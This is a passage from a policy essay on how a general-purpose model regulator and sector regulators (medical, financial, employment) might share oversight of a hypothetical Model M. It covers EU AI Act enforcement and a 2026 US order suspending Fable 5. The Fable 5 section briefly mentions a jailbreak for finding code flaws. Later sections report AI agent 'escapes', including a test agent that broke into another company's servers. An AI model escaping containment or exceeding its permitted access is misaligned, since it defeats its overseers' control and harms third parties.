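4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the product.
5. When the company later makes a listed change, it runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. If it fails, the company can't use the plan to release it.

This works well when the company controls the change, but the company doesn't control Model M. It can't list the developer's future changes, and the data and retraining methods in step 2 belong to someone else. It could offer to accept any new version of Model M that passes its tests, but that would come close to asking the FDA to approve in advance whatever changes the developer makes.

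Tests also catch only the problems their designers thought to check for. Suppose the company has stored notes from 1,000 patients who had the condition, 100 of whom needed an interpreter. The old version missed 90 of the 900 who didn't need an interpreter and 10 of the 100 who did. The new version misses 70 of the first group and 30 of the second. Both versions miss 100 patients in total, so the update would pass under a plan that limits only total misses, even though it triples the misses among patients who needed an interpreter.

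The company's simplest remedy is to keep using the old version. Developers often offer dated versions of a model and promise not to alter them, but eventually retire them. Anthropic, for example, has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and a new study with patients could easily take longer. Staying on an old version also leaves its security holes open, so a model regulator might want every customer to move to a repaired version within days while the medical regulator wants months of testing.

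### Engines and the aircraft that carry them

Aviation has long had a way to approve a component that many products use. In the United States, an engine manufacturer first shows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the engine meets safety standards specific to engines. For instance, tests must show that the engine can take in birds without creating a hazard and contain a fan blade that breaks off at full speed. The FAA then issues a certificate for the engine, and the manufacturer supplies operating limits and installation instructions. An aircraft manufacturer can rely on that certificate, but it must still show that the aircraft is safe with the engine installed.

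If engineers later find a dangerous fault in the engine, the FAA can order every American airline that uses the engine to inspect or repair it, whatever aircraft it is in. In April 2018, a fan blade broke in an engine on a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737. Fragments of the engine's outer cover smashed a window, and a passenger died. Within days, the FAA ordered ultrasonic inspections of the fan blades in many engines of the same type.

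The National Transportation Safety Board also found a weakness in the connection between engine and aircraft that separate approval of the two had not revealed. The cover was part of the aircraft, for which Boeing was responsible, and it broke because of how the blade's impact on the engine case spread into it. The Board recommended that the FAA require Boeing to work out where such an impact would be most dangerous and redesign the cover.

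A model regulator could copy several of these features. It could require the developer to number each version of Model M, publish its known limits, and warn customers before a significant change. The developer would also have to keep the old version available for, say, six months, unless it had a serious security fault. The regulator could also order a repair that reached every product built on the model. The medical regulator would still need to test the triage product with the new version, just as Boeing has to test the aircraft.

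The comparison with aviation is weaker for operating limits. An engine certificate can state a maximum temperature or thrust, but Model M has no such specification, nor one like a drug ingredient's. The FAA also certifies both engines and aircraft, so aviation is better evidence for separate approvals than for separate agencies.

### One model, two orders

Suppose a regulator, worried about suicide, orders the developer to make Model M refuse questions about dangerous doses of common drugs. Hospitals use the same model and need to ask it for the largest safe dose of paracetamol for a child. That is almost the same question, because the largest safe dose is roughly where the danger begins.

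If the hospitals' regulator only *permits* Model M to answer such questions, the developer can obey both regulators by refusing everyone. That may well be cheapest if hospitals are a small part of its business. Nurses then lose a useful tool even though no company has broken the law. A legal conflict arises only if the hospitals' regulator *requires* an answer, for example by making a dose check a condition of approving a hospital product. A rule against contradictory orders would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. The regulator that wants the refusal should have to ask who else depends on the answer.

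Separate configurations can often satisfy both regulators. The public assistant would refuse the question and the hospital version would answer it, much as Anthropic sells one model as Fable and Mythos with different safeguards. The developer could instead use verified access, checking that an account belongs to a hospital and then removing the restriction for it. Both methods work only if the developer can tell the two groups of users apart. A hospital's account is easy to recognise, but a nurse who asks the public assistant from her own phone looks like any other member of the public. The hospital also has to keep outsiders from using its account.

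A safeguard meant for other users can disrupt an approved product. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* explains that Anthropic's system sends potentially high-risk questions to a less capable model. If Model M did this, a question about an overdose patient might go to a model that the triage company had never tested. The hospital version would need this feature turned off, or the company would have to test both models.

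Some orders can't be met without changing the shared model. If Model M misreads the word "not", the fault is in the weights, and filters for one group of customers will at best hide it. If a regulator fears that thieves will steal the weights, restricting accounts won't help, and the developer may have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model itself. If the developer plans to publish the weights, hospitals and poisoners will get the same file. In these cases somebody has to decide which interest should prevail. Removing knowledge of drug doses would make no sense, since they are printed on the packet. Legislators might reasonably let a model regulator overrule a sector regulator on instructions that would help someone spread a virus, provided the model regulator first hears what medicine would lose.

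### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026 one government order cut off all of a model's customers within hours. At 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had launched that week (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

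The legal basis was export control. The government cited national security authorities, but Anthropic's statement did not name the agency or the statute. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which would explain why the order covered employees in the United States. Governments have mostly used export controls for physical goods such as advanced chips. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of these controls against frontier models.

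The order concerned only foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying. A developer that sells to the public doesn't normally know its users' nationality, and it can't build a system to check it in one evening. Verified access can resolve a conflict only if the developer has already verified the relevant fact about its users. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need ways to establish AI users' nationality.

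The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak in which a user asks Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had seen the technique find a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over such a narrow finding, nearly all releases of frontier models would stop.

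This account comes from a company that was losing business, and the government may have had evidence that it didn't share. But if Anthropic described the jailbreak correctly, officials faced a hard judgment. A bank's own security team would also ask a model to fix flaws in code, so officials had to decide whether the answers helped attackers more than existing models already did. That takes a capability evaluation and some knowledge of how defenders work. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

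In its statement, Anthropic told customers it was working to restore access to the models as soon as possible, but gave no date. It released a successor, Fable 5.1, later in the year.

Organisations that had built on Fable 5 had to use something else or stop. Anthropic's other models kept working, so many of these organisations could presumably switch to an older one. The damage was probably limited because the models were only days old, although Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access. A similar order a year after launch could do much more damage. Anthropic has been selling its models to more regulated industries, and its partner DXC plans to build Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on.

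Even switching to an older model would be a problem for the triage product. The order would arrive on a Friday night, and the hospital would have to choose between using the product with a replacement model nobody had approved and going without it. A change control plan could help, because the company can describe a switch to a named older version in advance. The company could test the fallback before launch and have the regulator approve both versions.

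Export law gives a sector regulator no obvious way to intervene in such an order. A statute for emergency withdrawals could require the government to tell the main sector regulators which model it was about to restrict, and let them request a short delay for named users such as hospitals. A week's delay adds little risk if the jailbreak lets people do little that they couldn't do with other models. But if someone is using Model M to attack power stations, a delay would be unsafe and the hospitals will have to rely on their fallback.

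### Three screens or one

When employers use the same model, they can harm qualified applicants by making it more likely that all of them reject the same person, even if no employer's error rate rises. Suppose three employers each use a screen that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the screens make errors independently, the chance that all three reject the same qualified person is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three employers use copies of one screen, and the person submits the same application to each, the chance is 20%.

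| Out of 10,000 qualified applicants | Three independent screens | Three copies of one screen |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by none | 5,120 | 8,000 |
| Rejected by one | 3,840 | 0 |
| Rejected by two | 960 | 0 |
| Rejected by all three | 80 | 2,000 |

Both columns contain 6,000 wrongful rejections. With one shared screen, fewer people are wrongly rejected, but the 2,000 who are can't get a job at any of the three employers. An employment regulator that audited each employer separately would find the same 20% error rate in both cases.

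Real employers would probably fall somewhere in between, because they give the same model different instructions. If the three screens act as one with probability *c* and independently otherwise, the chance of rejection by all three is

0.2*c* + 0.008(1 − *c*)

With *c* = 0.5 this is 10.4%, or 13 times the figure for independent screens.

Employers can also be worse off when they share a screening algorithm, even one that is more accurate than their own recruiters, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*. In an invented example, two firms each hire one of three candidates, one of whom is clearly the best, and a coin toss decides which firm picks first. Each firm's recruiters rank the best candidate first 50% of the time, second 30% and third 20%. An algorithm that both firms can buy ranks her first 54% of the time, second 28% and third 18%.

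If both firms use their own recruiters, the firm that picks first hires her 50% of the time. If it hires someone else, the other firm's recruiters independently judge the two who remain and choose her 65% of the time. They do so when they ranked her first, or second behind the person already hired. The chance that one of the firms hires her is therefore 50% + 50% × 65%, or 82.5%. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, and the chance is 54% + 28%, or 82%. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring her, averaged over the coin toss.

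| | The other firm uses its recruiters | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiters | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 44.0% | 41.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both will buy it. They then end up slightly worse off than if neither had bought it. The loss is tiny, and a much more accurate algorithm would remove it. But the problem can occur without any malfunction, and the firms have no reason to fix it themselves.

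In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) measured shared failures by dividing how often every system fails the same person by how often this would happen if errors were independent. In the example of the three screens, the result is 20% ÷ 0.8%, or 25. In their experiments, training systems on the same data reliably made them fail the same people more often. Building them on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects that depended a good deal on how the researchers adapted the model to each task. So two employers that both use Model M won't necessarily make the same mistakes, and a regulator would have to compare their decisions to find out whether they do.

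Later work casts doubt on whether buying from different developers solves the problem. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems for text, images and speech. On some inputs, every available system failed, and improving individual systems rarely reduced the number of these shared failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If every question had four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

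A shared screen can also have advantages. Using a theoretical model, Peng and Garg (2024) found in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* that a shared screen reduces the advantage of people who can submit many applications. With independent screens, each extra application is another chance of a lucky result, which favours applicants who have time to submit more.

An employment regulator could test for shared failure by sending the same applications through the hiring products that several employers use and counting the applicants whom every product rejects. Employers could then have a person review those applications. The test doesn't require access to the model's weights, but the employment regulator may need the model regulator's help to explain why the products agree. A bank examiner could use the same method to find borrowers whom every lender refuses.

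### How much finance depends on a few suppliers

Financial regulators have some of the best evidence on how far organisations share suppliers. On 26 October 2026, the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% used AI. According to Legal 500, most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. These findings therefore describe those firms rather than the whole sector.

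Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, and 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, meaning most important to their business. In the 2024 survey, outside suppliers had provided about a third of all reported uses. Much of the business goes to a few companies:

| Share held by the three largest suppliers | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 73% | 79% |
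| Models | 44% | 54% |

The earlier figures come from Lewis Silkin (2024) and the later ones from Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The rise is only suggestive, because the regulators changed the questions and the group of firms between surveys. The 2024 figure for models covers all reported model providers, while the 2026 figure covers only companies that supply models through an API. The 2026 percentages also count relationships with suppliers, not volume of use, so a bank that runs everything on one supplier counts the same as a bank trying out a chatbot.

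More worryingly, the survey found that 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms to oversee highly material systems from outside suppliers. Many firms described their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. If three developers supply most banks and each bank relies on its developer's assurances, the banks' separate checks may all miss the same fault.

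techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, a trade body's commentary on a plan that the government published in July 2026, describes one proposed remedy, a voluntary scheme in which a qualified assessor would examine an AI supplier once against agreed standards. Regulators could then accept the assessor's certificate as evidence of a basic level of care. This would spare hundreds of banks from asking the same developer the same questions. But a mistake by the assessor could affect every bank that relied on the certificate, so a bank should still test Model M on its own customers' questions.

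### Supervising critical suppliers

Britain and the EU both let financial authorities supervise some technology companies that aren't financial firms. Under the British regime, which Parliament created in 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The FCA, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Bank of England then supervise the supplier jointly. They can demand information, assess how well it would cope with disruption, and make and enforce rules for it. Their powers cover only the important services the supplier provides to the financial sector, and banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*.

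The rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no one for 18 months. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee of MPs, complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable" (Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*). In July 2026 the Treasury designated its first four companies, which belong to the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups.

The EU's version is part of its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. One of three European financial authorities takes the lead for each critical supplier. The lead authority can request documents, inspect premises and issue recommendations. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, the authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. It can't directly fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation, but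 national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. By July 2026 the European authorities had designated 19 suppliers.

Neither group included OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is developing frontier models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are less clear cases because they develop models themselves and sell other companies' models through their cloud services. The British designations apply to their cloud companies, and a model would be supervised only as part of a service that matters to the whole financial system. The Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as banks use more AI, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

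Designating Model M's developer would let financial regulators deal with it directly, rather than only through the banks. They could ask how it tests updates and how much warning it gives. But these regimes are mainly meant to keep a service running, so they are less suited to a model that is always available but gives thirty banks the same bad answer. British supervisors also couldn't have stopped the US government from restricting Fable 5. At most, they could have made sure that the developer and its customers were prepared for a sudden withdrawal.

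Claude Mythos Preview led financial authorities to pay more attention to what models can do. In April 2026, after the model found decades-old security flaws, large British banks began talks with their regulators and with national security bodies. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) concluded that advances in frontier AI had increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational failures. On 2 September, the FCA published a review of how firms were preparing for such models, and the Bank published an article on using them for defence. Neither introduced new rules, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*.

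Firms told the regulators that how much frontier models helped their cyber defence depended less on the model than on the tools, data and controls around it. A financial supervisor can examine those at each bank without evaluating the model. AISI is the body to assess whether the next model will be able to attack the same bank.

In October the FCA added that firms should stress-test their AI systems, keep fallbacks and understand how far they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A fallback is useful only if it still works when the main system fails. A bank's backup model may come from a different developer but run on the same cloud service as its main model. An outage at the cloud company would then disable both, but a supervisor who looked only at the bank's list of models would count two suppliers.

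## How the European Union divides the work

The EU's AI Act is the fullest legal test so far of the argument for two kinds of regulator. The AI Office has power over the developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities, including the existing supervisors of medical devices and banks, oversee most AI products. The European Parliament and Council of the EU changed this division in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with each change marked.

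### One office and 27 countries

The European Commission's AI Office is the only body that supervises general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and restrict access to it, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Each member state names at least one market surveillance authority to check AI products on the national market. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They also include AI that is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment.

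The Act relies heavily on existing regulators. The authority that already polices medical devices, toys or lifts is normally also the market surveillance authority for AI in those products. The financial supervisor normally has that role for high-risk AI that a bank uses in its financial services. In either field, a member state can choose another authority if it makes sure that authority and the existing regulator coordinate.

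The European Artificial Intelligence Board and a scientific panel connect the AI Office with the national authorities. Each member state has a representative on the Board, which discusses matters such as whether national authorities have enough staff. The scientific panel has 60 experts, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and they must be independent of AI developers. They can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, help it design evaluations, and advise national authorities on request. The panel gives member states a modest shared team of specialists, though they may have to pay for the experts' time.

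### Model M in Europe

Model M's four uses would fall to different supervisors:

| Use of Model M | Who supervises the product under the AI Act | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage | The medical-device authority | Yes |
| An independent company's job-screening product | A national market surveillance authority | Yes |
| The bank's guidance service | A national authority (the financial supervisor if the service is high-risk) | Probably not |
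| The developer's public assistant | The AI Office | Probably not |

In all four cases the AI Office supervises Model M itself. The medical-software company doesn't become a model developer under EU law, because its fine-tuning falls far below the Commission's threshold.

The high-risk rules probably do not cover the bank's service, because the list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and some insurance pricing but not general guidance about savings. The bank would still have to tell customers they were dealing with AI, and ordinary financial law would apply to what the service told them.

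Employers could also rank applicants with the public assistant instead of the screening product. If national authorities have reason to think a general assistant used directly for such a purpose breaks the rules, they must work with the AI Office to evaluate it. A national equality body that suspects discrimination can get the documents it needs through the market surveillance authority.

### When a national authority needs to know about the model

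Suppose Portugal's medical-device authority suspects that the triage product overlooks the word "not". Once the high-risk rules apply, the authority can use Article 75 of the Act to find out whether Model M is the cause.

1. The authority investigates the triage product and makes all appropriate efforts to get the information it needs about Model M.
2. If it can't finish the investigation without that information, it sends the AI Office a reasoned request.
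3. The AI Office enforces access to the information.
4. Within 30 days at most, the AI Office gives the authority whatever it considers relevant to whether the triage product complies with the Act.
5. The authority keeps the information confidential.

This makes it much easier, legally, to share a developer's secrets with a sector regulator. But the AI Office decides what is relevant, and it could leave out a language test that a medical inspector would recognise as important. The procedure also covers only high-risk systems, so a financial supervisor couldn't use it to investigate the bank's guidance service.

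During the authority's thirty-day wait, the ten hospitals in the earlier example, which each miss two extra cases a month, would together miss about 20 extra cases. The authority could restrict the triage product in the meantime, but only the AI Office could order the developer to repair Model M, and this procedure sets no deadline for the AI Office to decide.

The medical-software company may notice the fault before any authority does. The AI Office has opened a reporting channel for such downstream companies, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

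### When one company makes both

The original Act let the AI Office monitor and supervise a product if the same company had made both the product and the model. The Omnibus makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for such products, so national authorities can't enforce the AI Act against their makers. This also applies when one company made the model and another company in the same group made the product.

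The Omnibus added a second category, which covers AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who made the model. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, the new powers apply from 2 August 2026.

There are four exceptions to the first category. National authorities still supervise:

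- AI related to products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, cars and machinery;
- AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply or road traffic;
- AI provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions, as far as it falls under the rule that gives financial supervisors responsibility for high-risk AI;
- AI for the administration of justice.

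The third exception is oddly drafted, because the rule it refers to covers only financial institutions. Read literally, the exception would never apply to the police.

If Model M's developer sold its own triage product, the medical-device authority would therefore supervise it. But employment isn't among the exceptions, so if the developer sold a job-screening tool, the AI Office would supervise the developer, and a national authority would supervise the employers that used the tool. If an independent company sold an identical tool built on Model M, the national authority would supervise both that company and the employers.

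Which regulator oversees a hiring tool therefore depends on who owns the company that makes it. Premise (3) can't justify this, because judging the tool takes the same knowledge of hiring whoever owns the company. Premise (4) offers some support, since the developer can change both the tool and the model, and the AI Office can deal with that developer about both.

A national authority that suspects a fault in a product under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to act. The request must name the company and set out the facts and the suspected breach. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, either saying that it will use its powers or explaining why it won't. British law has no such duty to reply. But the EU procedure covers only products that the AI Office supervises, so a medical authority that suspected a fault in Model M couldn't use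 the procedure to demand a decision about the model.

If the AI Office investigates a company, it can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy data and question staff. It must give the company its preliminary findings before deciding that the company broke the law. The company can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. The AI Office must warn the national authority before it removes a product from that country's market.

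The maker of a high-risk system normally reports serious incidents to the authority in the country where the harm happened. If the AI Office supervises the system, the maker reports to the AI Office instead, which must pass the information to the country where the maker or its legal representative is based. Suppose Model M's developer has its EU representative in Ireland, and the developer's hiring tool unlawfully rejects applicants in Spain. This rule requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority, but not the Spanish one.

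### Arguments for and against centralising

The Commission originally proposed centralising oversight of "a large number of AI systems" in the AI Office, according to a Council of the EU document. According to the Omnibus's preamble, this makes enforcement more coherent because the Commission already has sole power over general-purpose models and these products reach so many people. The public assistant is the same product in Lisbon and Helsinki, so 27 authorities would gain little by testing it separately.

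The main argument against giving the AI Office these powers is that it becomes responsible for questions it has no special ability to answer, such as whether a hiring tool measures something the job requires. According to the preamble, this is why there are exceptions for fields with "specific sectoral supervision". National governments also wanted procedural protections for companies. MLex's *EU countries refine centralized governance in AI Act changes* reports that a redraft consolidated the AI Office's powers while adding guarantees of due process.

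Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, the AI Office and national authorities share enforcement, and people can use a dedicated tool to complain about systems the AI Office supervises. These complaints deserve quick answers, but under premise (5) and Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, answering them could also take staff away from evaluating models. The Omnibus requires the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure.

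Even when one institution does several jobs, its staff can't always share what they know across them. The Commission enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Both laws can apply to Grok on X, but according to the preamble, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

The Omnibus also increased the role of sector rules. It removed AI in machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and told the Commission to write similar requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The Commission must also specify, by August 2027, where existing product law protects people well enough to replace some of the Act's high-risk duties. Lawmakers therefore centralised the supervision of many products made by model developers, but moved the rules for machinery closer to machinery experts. This division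 roughly matches the case for two regulators, except in fields such as hiring.

### Models first, uses later

The two halves of the Act start at different times:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Most high-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
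| 2 August 2028 | Most high-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

The triage product may fall under both of the last two rows, because the list of sensitive uses includes emergency triage of patients. The Omnibus clarifies that such a product goes through the medical-device assessment, but it sets a separate date for each group, and it isn't obvious which date applies.

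For at least 16 months, the EU has a regulator that can enforce rules on AI models, while national authorities can't yet enforce most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Article 75's 30-day procedure has little use until they can. In the meantime, existing medical-device and financial law gives patients and bank customers some protection.

Products already on sale get longer to comply. If the medical-software company sells even one copy of the triage product before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties until it makes a significant change to it. (Makers of products for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest.) Lawyers could disagree about whether a new version of Model M is such a change. If it is, the model's developer could suddenly bring the triage product under the new rules; otherwise, the product could start behaving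 very differently and still be exempt.

The delay happened partly because many regulators weren't ready. Member states were supposed to have their authorities in place by 2 August 2025. Eleven months later, the Omnibus cited delays in setting up these authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, along with the lack of technical standards. It doesn't say how many countries were late.

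Equipping an authority is also harder than naming one. The Act requires each country to have enough permanent staff with a deep understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks. Small countries will struggle to hire such people when AISI and the AI Office want them too. Governments must report on their authorities' money and staff every two years. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the rules for AI used in hiring apply, which would leave little time to fix a shortage.

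### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers. (*The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, says 29 August.) One set concerned security, outside evaluations, and how developers monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data.

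The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the companies had filed reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

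The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company over the incidents.

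Four months is too short to judge a regulator, and asking questions first is normal. But the AI Office's place within the European Commission is a weakness. The Act requires national authorities to act independently, whereas the Commission is a political body that also negotiates trade with the United States. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could worsen the dispute. If an investigation started late, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was a lack of evidence or diplomacy.

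### Tests before release

OpenAI and Anthropic may also argue that the Act didn't cover the incidents. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that this exemption generally covers internal research models and testing before release. He thinks the Digital Services Act does little to fill the gap, because it covers platforms and search engines rather than models a company keeps to itself.

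Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches. Virkkunen has replied to critics that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The best textual support for her view is Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks from developing them, as well as from selling and using them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

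LawAI also mentions the argument that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of development, although enforcement can't begin until launch. This would cover Model M during training, but it wouldn't obviously cover OpenAI's research model, which the company says it never planned to release.

The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. This exception seems not to apply to OpenAI's test, even though the agent broke into another company's servers, because OpenAI had intended the test to stay inside an isolated environment.

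The Commission's case looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI released. For the research model, the Commission would probably have to show that OpenAI's duties as a developer of released models also cover how it tests unreleased ones.

The difficulty comes partly from the Act's origins in product-safety law, which mostly applies once a company sells something. That works for the triage product, which can't harm patients until a hospital uses it, but less well for a model that can do harm before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based trigger would avoid the dispute and let lawmakers keep the research exclusion for universities and small companies.

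## How the United Kingdom and the United States divide the work

Neither the United Kingdom nor the United States has an equivalent of the EU's AI Office. Both have many sector regulators with powers over how people use AI, and both have a small government institute that tests frontier models if developers agree. As of early December 2026, neither Parliament nor Congress had created a model regulator. For Model M, the work divides roughly like this:

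| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (the product) and, in England, the Care Quality Commission (the hospital) | Food and Drug Administration (the product) |
| The bank's guidance service | Financial Conduct Authority | Securities and Exchange Commission for investment advice, banking regulators for much of the rest |
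| Job screening | Equality and Human Rights Commission, and the Information Commissioner's Office for applicants' data | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission |
| The public assistant | Information Commissioner's Office, Competition and Markets Authority and, in certain circumstances, Ofcom | Federal Trade Commission |
| Model M itself | No regulator; AISI tests by agreement | No federal regulator; a federal centre tests by agreement, and some states regulate large developers |

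### Britain's 19 regulators

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the British government planned to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" by the country's existing expert regulators (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Six months later another minister, Kanishka Narayan, listed some of the laws that already applied to AI, including those on data protection, competition, equality and online safety (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Because Clark said "most", her answer left room to regulate some systems differently. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill to create them.

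In January 2026, Liz Kendall and Peter Kyle, the UK ministers for technology and business, wrote to 19 regulators asking them to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on their progress every year (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*). The 19 include the regulators of medicines, hospitals, banks, schools, railways and water companies.

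The ministers described these as the sectors where AI has the most potential, which isn't the same as where it could do the most harm. The list omits Ofcom, which was investigating X over Grok's images at the time, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would be one of the main regulators of a biased job-screening tool. Both keep their legal powers, but neither was asked for a plan.

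This approach suits context harms, because each regulator can judge products in the field it knows. It works less well for a fault in Model M, because these regulators mainly have powers over companies that can't repair the model. The approach also depends on what each regulator has legal authority over, which is why the Mills Review had to ask whether financial law covers general assistants.

### What AISI can do without legal powers

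AISI is a research organisation inside the government's technology department. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that AISI "is not a regulator". According to the committee, voluntary cooperation can't guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

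According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee was already concerned in 2024 by reports that AISI couldn't get some models for testing before release, even though developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to share them.

AISI has still achieved a lot by agreement with companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and with attracting good technical staff despite paying less than companies do. A regulator with strong powers but weak staff might have found far fewer vulnerabilities. Other countries' institutes, including the American one, also use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations.

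In September 2026, however, AISI's access came into doubt. Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days but can no longer take it for granted.

A British law making access compulsory might not have prevented this. In the earlier condition for cooperation, a developer weighed the value of free testing (*F*) and the penalty for refusing (*K*) against the expected cost of legal trouble (*p* × *L*). If a foreign government threatens to make sharing cost the developer *W*, the condition becomes

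*F* + *K* > *p* × *L* + *W*

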